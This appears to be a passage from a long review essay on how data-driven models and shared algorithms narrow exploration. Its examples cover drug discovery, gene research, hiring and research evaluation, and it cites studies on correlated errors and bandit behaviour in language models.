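The data on molecules are just as uneven. *Black-box data* (Naef and Bronstein, 2026) cites a count of 11,016 high-quality structures of a protein with a small molecule attached. These structures covered more than 500 protein families, but over 45% came from ten of them. Models that predict how such pairs fit together do much better on pairs that resemble their training examples. Scientists also rarely publish failed experiments, so the training data contain few examples of molecules that don't work. This differs from selective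 labels, because the scientists did observe those outcomes.

Naef and Bronstein contrast this with AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of single proteins. They think it succeeded partly because its training data covered most of the shapes found in nature. Naef co-founded a company that generates biological data for AI, so he stands to gain from the view that better data are the answer, but the count of structures supports that view.

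### Genes that drop out of the write-up

Genome-wide experiments ought to reduce the imbalance, because they measure thousands of genes at once instead of starting with one that researchers already favour. Little-studied genes often appeared among the statistically significant results across 450 studies comparing people's genomes, 296 studies of which proteins bind to each other, 148 studies of gene activity and 15 screens that altered genes one by one.

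However, the scientists who ran these experiments mostly left such genes out of their papers' titles and abstracts. The hits they mentioned there came disproportionately from the most-studied fifth of all genes. In the studies comparing genomes, the median hit was already better studied than 75% of genes, and the median hit named in a title or abstract was better studied than 85%. Later papers that cited these experiments either repeated the original choice or corrected it only slightly.

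Since 2001, papers on less popular genes have tended to get more citations, although genome-wide studies show no clear gain. Convenience therefore seems to explain the neglect of obscure genes better than a fear that papers on them will attract little attention. Scientists were more likely to highlight a gene if a supplier already stocked the DNA needed to work with it. In studies of gene activity, they were about four times as likely to highlight one if they knew of a compound that affects it.

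Of the genes that an American government programme had identified as promising targets for Alzheimer's disease, 44% had never appeared in the title or abstract of a paper on the disease. Scientists may not have ignored these genes, since an abstract has little room. But a model trained on abstracts would learn almost nothing about them, while training it on the full lists of hits could let it search more widely than the scientists who compiled those lists.

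### The streetlight effect

*The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) shows that accurate data can lead even people who reason perfectly well to search where they already have information. The title refers to an old joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

In the paper's model, several companies choose among projects over two rounds. Each company pays for its own exploration, but everyone sees the results of the first round before choosing again. Several companies can pick the same project without reducing its value. One example has five companies and five projects. Each project has a 70% chance of being worth 0, a 10% chance of being worth 6 and a 20% chance of being worth 15, so an unknown project is worth 3.6 on average.

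Now suppose everyone learns that one project is worth 6. A company that picks it twice earns 12. A company that explores alone expects 3.6 in the first round. In the second, it has a 20% chance of having found a project worth 15 and otherwise picks the one worth 6, for an average of 7.8. Its expected total is 11.4, which is 0.6 less than if it hadn't explored. The other four companies would each gain 1.8 on average from what it learned, but it has no reason to count their gains. Since every company reasons the same way, none of them explores.

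| What everyone knows at the start | Average earnings per company | Chance that someone finds a project worth 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.6 | 67% |
| One project is worth 0 | 13.5 | 59% |
| One project is worth 6 | 12 | 0% |
| One project is worth 15 | 30 | 100% |

The loss comes from companies relying on one another to explore, as in Komiyama and Noda's hiring model. Knowing about the middling project does no harm by itself, because if one company took it in the first round while the others tried the four unknown projects, the companies would average about 15.4 each. A single company that ran all five projects would avoid the loss.

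Data help when they reveal the best project and do little harm when they reveal a bad one. Revealing a middling project is also harmless if the best ones are so common that companies look for them anyway, or so rare that looking isn't worth the cost.

#### The experiment

Hoelzemann and colleagues tested this in December 2024 with 180 participants, who played in groups of five. Each group faced five mountains, each hiding a topaz, a ruby or a diamond, in increasing order of value. In some rounds, the players began with no information, and in others they knew what one mountain contained.

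Revealing a ruby reduced the share of unknown mountains that groups explored by 38.6 percentage points. In rounds that had a diamond, it cut the chance of finding one by 56%. Group earnings fell by only about 5%, because rubies still paid fairly well. An institution that tracked only its average returns might barely notice that it had stopped finding diamonds. Revealing a topaz had no significant effect, and revealing a diamond raised earnings considerably.

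These figures replace those in an earlier version of *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*, which reported that data on one project could lower individual earnings by 11% and the chance of finding the best project by 52%. The loss of discoveries was nearly the same in both experiments.

Competition weakened the effect. When a mountain paid only the first three players who chose it, revealing a ruby no longer reduced earnings, though groups still explored less. When only the first player was paid, the effect disappeared. Drug companies fall somewhere in between. A patent stops rivals from copying a molecule, but once one company shows that a target works, others can design their own molecules for it.

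#### Promising genes that delayed better ones

Hoelzemann and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in real research on the genes behind diseases. One example is Tangier disease, which is rare and causes extremely low levels of "good" cholesterol. In 1982 a study found a moderate link to a gene called APOA1, and scientists concentrated on it. They didn't identify the real cause, another gene called ABCA1, until 1999. Early work on Gardner syndrome, which causes growths in the colon, found only weak leads. Scientists searched more broadly and found the cause in 1991, eight years before they found the cause of Tangier disease, although the two diseases had received similar numbers of publications.

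For a systematic test, the researchers used a database that scores the evidence linking each gene to each disease. They sorted diseases by the score of the best gene found before 2000 and checked whether scientists had found a high-scoring one by 2019. Diseases whose best early gene had a middling score were less likely to get a high-scoring one than diseases whose early genes all scored poorly. In the paper's summary, the gap is 16 percentage points and the average delay is 2.8 years, but in its detailed comparison they are 11 points and 1.7 years. The two parts of the paper also give different numbers of diseases, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

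Even among diseases where scientists eventually found a high-scoring gene, a middling early lead was associated with a longer wait, so the pattern isn't just due to some diseases having no better gene to find. Scientists also tend to start with human genes that have a counterpart in mice, because experiments on them are cheaper. For some diseases, more of these genes happen to be middling leads. Those diseases had fewer and later breakthroughs too, which makes it more likely that the early leads caused the delay.

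The database's scores are an imperfect measure of a gene's value because they depend partly on how many sources support a link. A gene can therefore score highly partly because it is widely studied. Genes with higher scores do lead to more patents and approved drugs, but these outcomes also depend on how much attention a gene receives.

As in the experiment, the effect depended on competition. A middling lead reduced the chance of a breakthrough by 17 percentage points in the quarter of diseases with the fewest scientists, but had no significant effect in the quarter with the most. Rare diseases with few specialists may therefore be most at risk from a model that points everyone to the same promising gene.

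### Why companies avoid novel drugs

Drug companies have reasons to avoid unfamiliar projects even when they know those projects are valuable. Krieger, Li and Papanikolaou, in *Missing Novelty in Drug Development*, measured novelty by comparing each drug candidate's chemical structure with those of earlier candidates that had reached human trials. The similarity of two molecules, A and B, is

number of chemical fragments they share ÷ number of different fragments in A and B together

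A candidate's score is its similarity to the earlier drug it most resembles, so a low score means the candidate is novel. Mevacor, the first statin (a type of cholesterol drug) to be approved, scored 0.25. Zocor, approved four years later, scored 0.82 because it closely resembles Mevacor. More than 15% of new candidates scored above 0.8. The score can mislead because two structurally different drugs may do the same job in the body.

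A drug candidate one standard deviation more novel than another for the same disease was 24% less likely to win approval (a 7.6% chance instead of 10%, for example). However, the novel candidate's patents were worth about 10% more, judging by the company's stock market value. Drug companies take out patents early, so this value already allows for the risk of failure. Just as a venture capital firm can raise its success rate while missing breakthroughs, a model trained to predict approval would rank novel drugs lower even though they are better investments on average.

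Krieger and colleagues think companies avoid these investments because a run of failures could leave them short of money. To test this, they used Medicare Part D, a 2003 reform that extended prescription drug insurance for older Americans. The reform was worth most to companies whose drugs for older people still had years of patent protection left. They compared these companies with others that sold as much to older people and had as much patent protection overall, but with less of it on the drugs older people used.

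The companies that gained more money developed more drugs, and the increase came from novel ones. For each 10% rise in research spending, they developed 10% to 16% more novel drugs but at most 3% more close copies. The new drugs included treatments for children and young adults, so the companies weren't just responding to demand from older patients. Among listed companies, the effect was strong in those that had been short of cash and absent in those with large reserves.

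More demand for drugs doesn't have the same effect. Healthcare Economist (2025), a blog, describes a study by Dranove, Garthwaite and Hermosilla of trials that companies launched because the same reform had enlarged the market. The drugs tested weren't scientifically novel, although some combined existing approaches in new ways. A larger market apparently encouraged companies to do more of what they already knew, whereas a financial cushion let them take risks. A company that can't afford a failure may therefore not explore, even with better predictions.

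### Predictions that widen the search

Predictions can also draw companies towards genes they had overlooked. A genome-wide association study compares the genomes of people with and without a disease to find which genetic differences are associated with the disease. It scans every gene, so a gene can appear in the results without a long record of research.

Tranchero (2023), in *Finding Diamonds in the Rough*, found that the average number of patent applications on a gene-disease combination more than doubled after a study reported a link between the two. Applications showed no sign of rising beforehand, and companies usually learned of the links only on publication, so the reports probably caused the increase.

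On average, each paper in Tranchero's data reported 14 new links, of which 12 were false positives, meaning that larger studies later failed to confirm them. Over a third of patent applications pursued false positives, and these applications didn't lead to new drugs or highly cited patents. If companies had picked links at random, the share would have been about 86%, so they evidently had other evidence to go on.

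Companies that had already researched a gene, even for another disease, were better at judging the new links than companies that had not. They made fewer investments, avoided more false positives and missed fewer real opportunities. Deferring to the predictions therefore meant investing in some false links, but ignoring the predictions would have meant missing real ones.

Dunham notes that targets with genetic support are more likely to lead to successful drugs, and that genome-wide studies keep finding links to neglected genes. By one count, drug developers had not yet worked on 1,121 of the 1,914 diseases that such studies had covered.

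A model trained on past successes can also produce something new. Tranchero describes research by Stokes and colleagues (2020), who trained a model on data about existing antibiotics and used it to score other molecules by their structure. It identified a new antibiotic among molecules whose effect on bacteria was unknown. The predictions didn't require a theory of why the drug worked, and the researchers could check them in a laboratory far more cheaply than in a human trial.

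Well-studied genes can also have undiscovered roles. When Dunham worked on a gene called C4 as a graduate student, its role in the immune system seemed well established. Nearly 30 years later, other researchers showed that variation in C4 contributes to schizophrenia.

### AI-designed drugs in 2026

Companies have mostly used AI to design new molecules for targets they already knew. *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports that programmes of this kind were the largest group among the AI programmes at small drug companies that IQVIA, a health data company, examined. Fewer programmes used AI to find the target itself. According to IntuitionLabs, a 2024 analysis counted 67 AI-discovered molecules among 6,147 drugs in clinical development, and only 24 drugs with AI-discovered targets.

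The choice of targets also depends on the available data. *From Lab to Clinic* mapped the pipelines of six AI drug companies and found that the same well-known targets, including two used in cancer immunotherapy, appeared in several of them. *Computer-aided drug discovery* attributes the large number of cancer programmes mainly to the abundance of data on kinases, a family of proteins that many cancer drugs block. But none of these counts compares AI companies with conventional ones, which also crowd around known targets, so they don't show that AI has narrowed drug development.

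AI-designed drugs have done well in early trials and about as well as other drugs in later ones. The best-known count is Jayatunga and colleagues' *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024). According to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, 21 of 24 drugs succeeded in Phase 1 and four of ten in Phase 2. Roland's newer figures follow the same pattern. At small companies, 75% of AI programmes passed Phase 1, well above the rate for similar programmes without AI, but AI programmes did no better in Phase 2.

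*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a plausible explanation. Phase 1 mainly tests whether the molecule is safe and behaves well in the body, which AI seems to be good at predicting. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients, and AI has shown no clear advantage there. Known targets may also have made Phase 1 easier, because companies already had some idea of the side effects of acting on them. Jayatunga and colleagues raise this possibility, though they found at least three molecules with novel targets that had passed Phase 1.

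There is still very little Phase 2 evidence. Four successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%. To reliably tell a success rate of 50% from the usual 33%, researchers would need results from about 60 drugs. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* adds that companies report many of the results themselves and use the label "AI-discovered" for anything from one step of the process to all of it.

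No AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval by October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Zasocitinib was the closest, with a decision due in early 2027, but its developers combined machine learning with physics-based simulation, so whether it counts as AI-discovered is disputed. It acts on TYK2, the same target as Bristol Myers Squibb's existing drug Sotyktu, and beat Sotyktu in a direct comparison in psoriasis, as Gardner (2026) reports in *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test*. Developing another drug for a target that an existing drug already acts on is exploitation, though patients may well benefit from it.

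Rentosertib is a better test of exploration because AI helped to find its target, TNIK, and design the molecule. In a small Phase 2 trial, patients on the best dose improved on a measure of lung capacity compared with those on a placebo, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development*. Verge Genomics also used AI to identify a drug for the nerve disease ALS, but Bilodeau reports that the drug failed to get beyond an early trial.

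## Many institutions relying on the same model

A studio that turns down a good script may never find out that it was wrong unless another studio makes the film. Box-office results are public, so the first studio and the rest of the industry can learn from the film. The second studio may make it because its taste is different, without meaning to explore. This accidental exploration weakens under *algorithmic monoculture*, in which many institutions decide with the same model or with models that make the same errors.

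Suppose ten studios each have a 70% chance of wrongly rejecting a good script. If their judgements are independent, the chance that all ten reject it is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. If they all follow one model with the same error rate, that chance is 70%. A good script gets three offers on average in both cases, but with the shared model 30% of good scripts get ten offers and the rest get none.

Using several models helps if their errors differ. With two independent models, each used by five studios, 49% of good scripts get no offer, and with five models 17% do. Models with similar biases help less. If each of the ten studios has its own model, but every model rejects half of the good scripts 50% of the time and the other, more unusual half 90% of the time, each model still rejects 70% of good scripts on average. About 17% of good scripts then get no offer, roughly the same as with five independent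 models, and nearly all of these are unusual.

### A more accurate algorithm can lead to worse hires

A shared algorithm can do harm even in a single round of hiring, before anyone has had a chance to learn from the results. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two companies that each hire one person from the same pool. Each company can use its own ranking or a more accurate one from a common vendor. They choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked person still available. If both use the algorithm and it underrates the best candidate, that person can easily miss both jobs. With separate rankings, the second company judges the candidates independently and may not repeat the mistake.

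Suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to whoever hires them. A company's own ranking puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm's does 60% of the time. The table shows the average value of a company's hire under one of the paper's models of error, where rankings with more pairs of candidates in the wrong order are less likely.

| This company uses | Other company uses its own ranking | Other company uses the algorithm |
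|---|---|---|
| Its own ranking | 1.241 | 1.227 |
| The algorithm | 1.282 | 1.239 |

Each company does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it. They get 1.239, slightly less than the 1.241 they would have had if both had kept their own rankings. The best candidate goes unhired 12.4% of the time instead of 11.6%. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under this model of error, for any set of candidate values and any level of accuracy in the companies' own rankings, there is a more accurate algorithm that has this effect.

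The loss in this example is tiny, and it would disappear if the algorithm were much more accurate. The losses in the paper's own examples are also modest. In one, the total value of the hires falls by about 4%, and in another, with three companies, each gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. Under a different standard model of error, sharing an algorithm makes no difference. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), which puts a limit on the loss in a similar hiring market, concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there. But none of these results includes the value of what companies learn from their hires, so they leave out the main harm from lost exploration.

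### Applicants rejected everywhere

The best field evidence comes from pymetrics, a company whose software screened applicants for 156 employers. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each job, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff from random people in its database, so the model favours applicants who play like those staff. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed about 4 million applications that pymetrics scored between 2018 and 2022.

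The models recommended against 42% of applications on average, which usually meant rejection. If each decision were independent with a 42% chance of rejection, about 3% of people who applied for four positions would be rejected from all of them, as would fewer than one in 5,000 of those who applied for ten. The actual rates were 10% for people who applied for four positions and 4% for those who applied for ten. Rejection from every position was also more common than the researchers' own baseline predicted, even though that baseline allows for some positions being harder to get than others.

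These people were mostly scored by different models from one vendor, pymetrics, and few were scored by the same model twice. The models all used the same game results because pymetrics reuses an applicant's results for up to 330 days.

Total rejection isn't necessarily a mistake, since ten accurate, independent recruiters would also all reject a weak applicant. As a comparison, Bommasani and colleagues examined 83,000 fictitious applications that earlier researchers had sent to 108 large American companies, and found that rejections matched what independent decisions would produce. But the earlier researchers had designed the applications to be about equally appealing, so there were few weak ones for everybody to reject. The comparison therefore can't show that sharing a vendor caused the extra rejections. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, says in an interview with Smith (2026), in *Q&A*,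 that the study contains no causal evidence. The study also has no data on how well the rejected applicants would have done the jobs.

The researchers then ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. Applying more widely would have helped, but less than with independent models. For applicants to bring their risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, they would have to apply for 25 positions related to their earlier choices, instead of ten.

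### How often different language models make the same mistakes

Institutions could buy from different vendors to keep some variety, but with language models this may achieve less than they expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

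Kim and colleagues also had 20 language models rate real résumés. They then simulated 20 companies hiring for the same job, each using a randomly chosen model and interviewing its top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the companies had chosen applicants independently and 75% if they had all used the same model. Some of those left out were presumably poor candidates. In a related simulation, companies hired the best people when they used the newest models, which were more alike than a random selection but also more accurate. A company that cares only about this year's hires may therefore have little reason to choose an unusual model.

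A standard formula converts correlated errors into an equivalent number of independent judges. If N judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, their average is only as reliable as that of

N ÷ [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

independent judges. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), the errors of agents running the same model had a correlation of 0.68, so ten agents were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters.

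Using models from different developers did little to diversify errors in a test of three older models. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. The correlation probably overstates how similarly the models reason. If three forecasters independently give a coin roughly a 50% chance of landing heads, their errors will all be in the same direction whichever way it lands.

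*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) raises a similar problem with the multiple-choice results. Suppose two models each get 70% of questions right. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 9% of questions. But if the same 30% are too hard for any model, both will be wrong on 30%. When Jo and colleagues reanalysed the data Kim and colleagues had used and allowed for the difficulty of each question, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some of it reversed.

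However, this correction works worst when models really are alike. If a comparison includes only OpenAI's models, a question that all of them get wrong looks hard. Jo and colleagues could detect the similarity of OpenAI's models only after adding models from other developers. In a more varied collection of models, they concluded that some monoculture did exist.

If every model underrates an unusual applicant, the applicant gets no trial, whether the models learned from the same data or the résumé lacks the relevant facts. A model trained on different data could help in the first case but not in the second.

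More recent models still tend to make the same errors. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models, including GPT-5.6, on ten sets of questions. They scored shared errors on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is the maximum, adjusting for some wrong answers being especially tempting. They also measured how similar the models' writing was, using a compression program to detect shared patterns. The pairs with the most similar writing scored 0.167 for shared errors, and the least similar scored 0.086. An institution could use such a test to choose a model that differs from its competitors' models, but even the least similar pairs shared more errors than expected by chance.

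Taking a vote among models can discard the variety that remains in their answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, though with so many models some of those answers were probably lucky guesses. If 15 institutions had each acted on a different model's answer, at least one would nearly always have been right, while a single institution that followed the vote would have been wrong much more often.

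### The case for a shared system

Hedden and Raghavan, who reject most objections to monoculture, accept that separate models have an advantage in exploration. They consider people who repeatedly choose between two options and always take the one with the better record. Everyone starts with the same small sample. They prove that, over a long enough period, several groups that learn separately are more likely than a single group that shares all its results to produce the data needed to identify the better option, because each group gets its own chance to recover from bad luck.

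They reply that a shared system can also pool what its users know. In the earlier example, an employer that had hired only five of a new and better kind of applicant had about a 58% chance of giving up on them for good under greedy selection. The table extends this to ten employers and assumes that each model updates after every hire.

| Arrangement | Chance that all ten employers give up on the better kind | Average share of employers that give up |
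|---|---|---|
| One shared model, based on five trial hires | 58% | 58% |
| Ten separate models, each based on five different trial hires | under 1% | 58% |
| One shared model, based on all 50 trial hires | 13% | 13% |

When employers use separate models, at least one of them almost certainly discovers that the new kind is better, but most still get it wrong unless they hear about the discovery. Pooling their data usually leads all of them to the right answer, but there is a 13% chance that none of them reach it.

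Hedden and Raghavan simulated companies hiring repeatedly from 100 candidates over 200 rounds. Separate models did better than an ordinary shared one, even though the companies couldn't all hire the same person and so had to try some lower-ranked candidates. But a shared model that pooled all the companies' starting information lost much less value over the whole period than the separate models, and produced about as much evidence about who the best candidates were.

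A shared system could also explore deliberately by adding an exploration bonus to its scores. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that users would welcome this, because nobody wants to buy a car that is probably second-best in order to inform future customers. But they note that Google, Netflix and LinkedIn already show users some results that the companies expect to be slightly worse, and users haven't left because of it. Pooling the judgements of hundreds of hiring managers would also require a vendor to keep asking for them, which could defeat the purpose of buying a model.

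The reply is convincing about what a shared system could do, but a vendor that sells one greedy model to everybody provides neither benefit. Keeping institutions separate is a cruder solution, though it doesn't depend on good design.

### Why separate institutions also explore too little

Separate institutions have the same problem as the players in the streetlight experiment, because each pays for its own trials while its rivals learn from them for free. Suppose it costs a company $100,000 to try an unfamiliar kind of candidate, with a 10% chance of a discovery worth $500,000 to each of ten companies. The expected benefit is $500,000 across all ten but only $50,000 to the company that runs the trial, so no company will pay for it alone.

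The economists Patrick Bolton and Christopher Harris modelled this in *Strategic Experimentation* (1999) as a bandit problem in which several players see one another's results. Each player is tempted to let the others experiment. They also found that a player may experiment more in the hope that a good result will encourage others to join in and produce information the first player can use. This incentive reduces the shortfall in experimentation but doesn't remove it.

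A company that hid its results would keep more of the benefit, but its rivals would have to repeat its failures. A vendor that serves all ten companies could avoid this by running the trial with one client, splitting the $100,000 among all ten and sharing the result with them.

### Copying the leaders

Institutions can also become alike by imitating whoever is doing best, even without a shared model. *Improving Today, Narrowing Tomorrow* (Almirall and Tucci, 2026) simulates an industry of 100 companies, each defined by 48 yes-or-no decisions whose effects depend on one another. A company first tries to improve by changing one decision at a time, and it can learn from others only when no single change helps.

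The simulation's measure of diversity fell by 0.140 when companies copied the best competitor they could see. It fell by only 0.060 when they chose from a shared catalogue of practices common among leading companies, after checking how well each would suit them. Almirall and Tucci caution that the two arrangements differ in several ways, so the result doesn't show whether the catalogue or the checking preserved more diversity. But requiring every company to adopt the most popular practice worsened performance, which suggests local judgement matters.

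Popularity was also a poor guide after conditions changed. When the researchers completely changed which decisions worked well, fewer than one in twelve of the catalogue's practices lost support, although the practices now differed much less in how well they suited a given company. More diverse industries lost more from such a shock because more of their knowledge became outdated, but they still ended up with better results than uniform ones. The simulation contains no AI, so it can't predict how much diversity a real industry would lose by adopting a common model.

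Evidence from science suggests that AI can narrow a field while helping the people who use it. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao et al., 2026) analysed 41.3 million research papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but AI adoption was associated with a fall of nearly 5% in the range of topics studied. The study concerns the tools scientists use in their own research. Even if no funder or employer used a model to choose among scientists, the narrowing could come from AI working best where data are already plentiful.

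## Language models as advisers, and when people defer to them

Most of the models described so far learned from records of past selections, often from a single institution. A manager can also paste ten applications into a general language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and ask which applicants deserve an interview. A general model differs from one fitted to the institution's records in several ways that affect exploration, some of them for the better.

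A language model's training text covers far more than one institution's files. An employer that has never hired a self-taught programmer has no data on how such people perform, but there is plenty of public writing by and about them, so a language model doesn't have to judge them by extrapolating from graduates. But public text has gaps too. For example, scientists seldom publish studies that found no effect. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 26 language models for hypotheses, and every model proposed "no effect" less often than human scientists did.

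A language model also doesn't receive the outcomes of its advice by default. If a fitted model overrates a kind of applicant, retraining it on their results corrects the error, but a language model will keep overrating them unless somebody adds those results to the prompt or trains the model further.

A user can tell a language model the objective in words. An investment firm can ask for one possible breakthrough instead of five safe bets, or for the start-ups from which it would learn the most. A model trained on past successes would need a new label or scoring rule to do the same.

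The advice also enters the files that later models learn from. Suppose a reviewer would have given a proposal 6 points, sees that the adviser gave it 4, and settles on 5. The file records 5 as the reviewer's score. If the funder trains its next model on such files, and reviewers keep choosing scores halfway between their own judgment and each new model's, the original error of 2 points shrinks to less than 0.1 after five rounds. If reviewers move nine-tenths of the way towards the model, 1.2 points remain. If they copy the model's score, the error never shrinks, and the files appear to show that people and models agreed for years.

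### Language models in bandit problems

Researchers can give a language model a bandit problem by describing the options in words and reporting the result of each choice. In 2024 Krishnamurthy and co-authors found that robust exploration was rare among the models of the time, according to *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026). Those models are long out of date, but some newer ones have similar weaknesses.

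In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5 and a DeepSeek model choose between two planets that might hold gold. Each model played 200 games of 100 choices in each condition. When both planets yielded gold 25% of the time, the models usually settled on one early. At the least random setting, they chose the same planet at least 80% of the time in 90% or more of the games. This did not reduce the gold they could expect to find, because the planets were equally good.

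When one planet gave a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%, the models chose the better one in 95% to 98% of rounds at that setting. DeepSeek and Gemini switched after only 1% or 2% of their losses. But the models tended to try the better planet first, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have recovered from starting with the worse one. Adding randomness was no substitute for exploration. At the most random setting, Gemini's successes fell from about 74 per game to 50.

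The names of the options can affect a model's choices more than the results do. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, gave three models a choice of three options with fixed payoffs, so one trial of each was enough to find the best. In one task, the models recommended clothes to a user, and the prompt described the user's tastes and climate. The table shows regret as a share of the maximum, where 0% means always choosing the best option and 100% means always choosing the worst.

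| Selector | Random characters as names | Names that suggest the right answer | Names that suggest the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 16% | 4% | 86% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 47% | 7% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 15% | 7% | 56% |
| Upper confidence bound rule | 15% | 15% | 15% |

With helpful names, all three models did better than the standard exploring rule, which ignores names. With misleading names, they did far worse, because they kept choosing the options whose names sounded best. Gemini was misled much less in the other tasks. Each figure for a language model comes from only ten runs, but the differences are large. Applications are full of names that carry such associations, including colleges, past employers and film genres. An adviser that has learned these associations will often make a good first guess, but may be slow to test it.

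Austin and colleagues also warned the models that the names might mislead and told them to explore. The models then tried more options. This usually reduced regret when the names were misleading and increased it when they were helpful, though the size of the effect varied a lot.

More reasoning helps models interpret evidence more than it helps them gather it. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which one of four buttons shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. Players test buttons for a few rounds, then try to identify the 90% button. People were right about 61% of the time and GPT-5 mini did about as well, while perfect play would give 68%. Longer reasoning cut the losses from misreading the evidence by 10.9 percentage points on average, but cut the losses from badly chosen tests by only 3.0. Every language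 model chose tests less well than people did. However, the best button to test in this game is always the one that currently seems most likely to be the 90% button, so a model could do badly by spreading its tests too widely.

Stronger models can explore much more than weaker ones. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) let models explore unfamiliar simulated environments before giving them a task. Claude Opus 4.5 found about 90% of what there was to discover, and GPT-4.1 found about half. Exploring first raised Claude's later success rate by 8.6 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by 2.0. Training a model to complete tasks can reduce its exploration. Qwen3-4B's coverage fell from 28.5% to 18.8% after such training.

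An institution doesn't have to rely on a language model's own tendency to explore. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* describes research in which models explored better when they followed an explicit exploration algorithm. Harris and Slivkins (2025) found in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* that language models were worse than a simple linear regression at picking the best option from past data, but useful for suggesting what to try when there were very many options. A sensible arrangement might therefore have the language model suggest unfamiliar candidates and a bandit rule decide how many to try.

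### Rating new research

Language models tend to give new ideas middling ratings. In *Think-Probe-Respond*, Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026) had six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, rate the novelty of machine-learning ideas from 1 to 5. Most ratings were 3 or 4, and five of the six models never correctly identified an idea that experts had rated "highly novel". However, the models' written explanations often raised the same points as the experts'. Training a small classifier to predict the rating from a model's internal activity at the end of its reasoning improved the results by 22% over the best alternative. This suggests that the models detect more about novelty than their ratings reflect.

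Bunched ratings do little harm if they still put proposals in the right order, since funders choose from the top of the list. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models ordered 2,267 British grant applications. The best model, Gemma 3 27B, had an average correlation of 0.19 with individual reviewers, slightly below the reviewers' correlation of 0.24 with one another. For members of the final panels, the gap was much wider, at 0.14 compared with 0.38. The models were given only part of each application, so these figures may understate what they can do.

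Agreement with reviewers is a poor goal if reviewers undervalue novelty. Bao and colleagues had 6,749 scientists rate ideas that AI had generated from the scientists' own papers. The scientists' willingness to adopt an idea depended more than twice as much on how likely it was to be true as on how novel it was, and they preferred ideas that resembled their own. Without training on these ratings, no language model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists'. A version of Qwen3-14B that the researchers trained on them did much better, and in biology it picked the idea that the scientist considered more novel 69% of the time. But a funder that used a model trained on scientists' overall preferences would also reproduce their caution about novel ideas.

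In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026), human review scores for 126 conference papers had a correlation of 0.57 with later citations, compared with 0.24 to 0.38 for the language-model methods. The paper also cites a study of 8,586 accepted papers in which reviewers' scores had no correlation with a measure of how far a paper redirected later research. Human reviewers may therefore be good at predicting which papers will be popular but not at recognising breakthroughs.

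Other models have matched or beaten reviewers. *Pre-review to Peer review* (2025) found that gpt-oss-120b was at least as good as human experts at identifying papers that ended up in the top 1% by citations. Those papers were old enough to have a citation record, so the model's training text may have included discussion of them, which would make the task easier. In *ReviewGuard*, Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on citations instead of reviewers' opinions. It flagged 10.2% of the high-impact papers that a conference had rejected, compared with 1.8% for human reviewers. Although it still missed nine out of ten, this is good evidence that the choice of training label matters, and that a model trained on a better label can find work that people overlook.

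### A preference for machine-written text

A language model that screens job applicants may also favour those who used a language model. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés written before language models were common and had several models rewrite them. Most of the models favoured their own versions over the originals, even after the researchers controlled for quality, and GPT-4o was among the most biased. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés.

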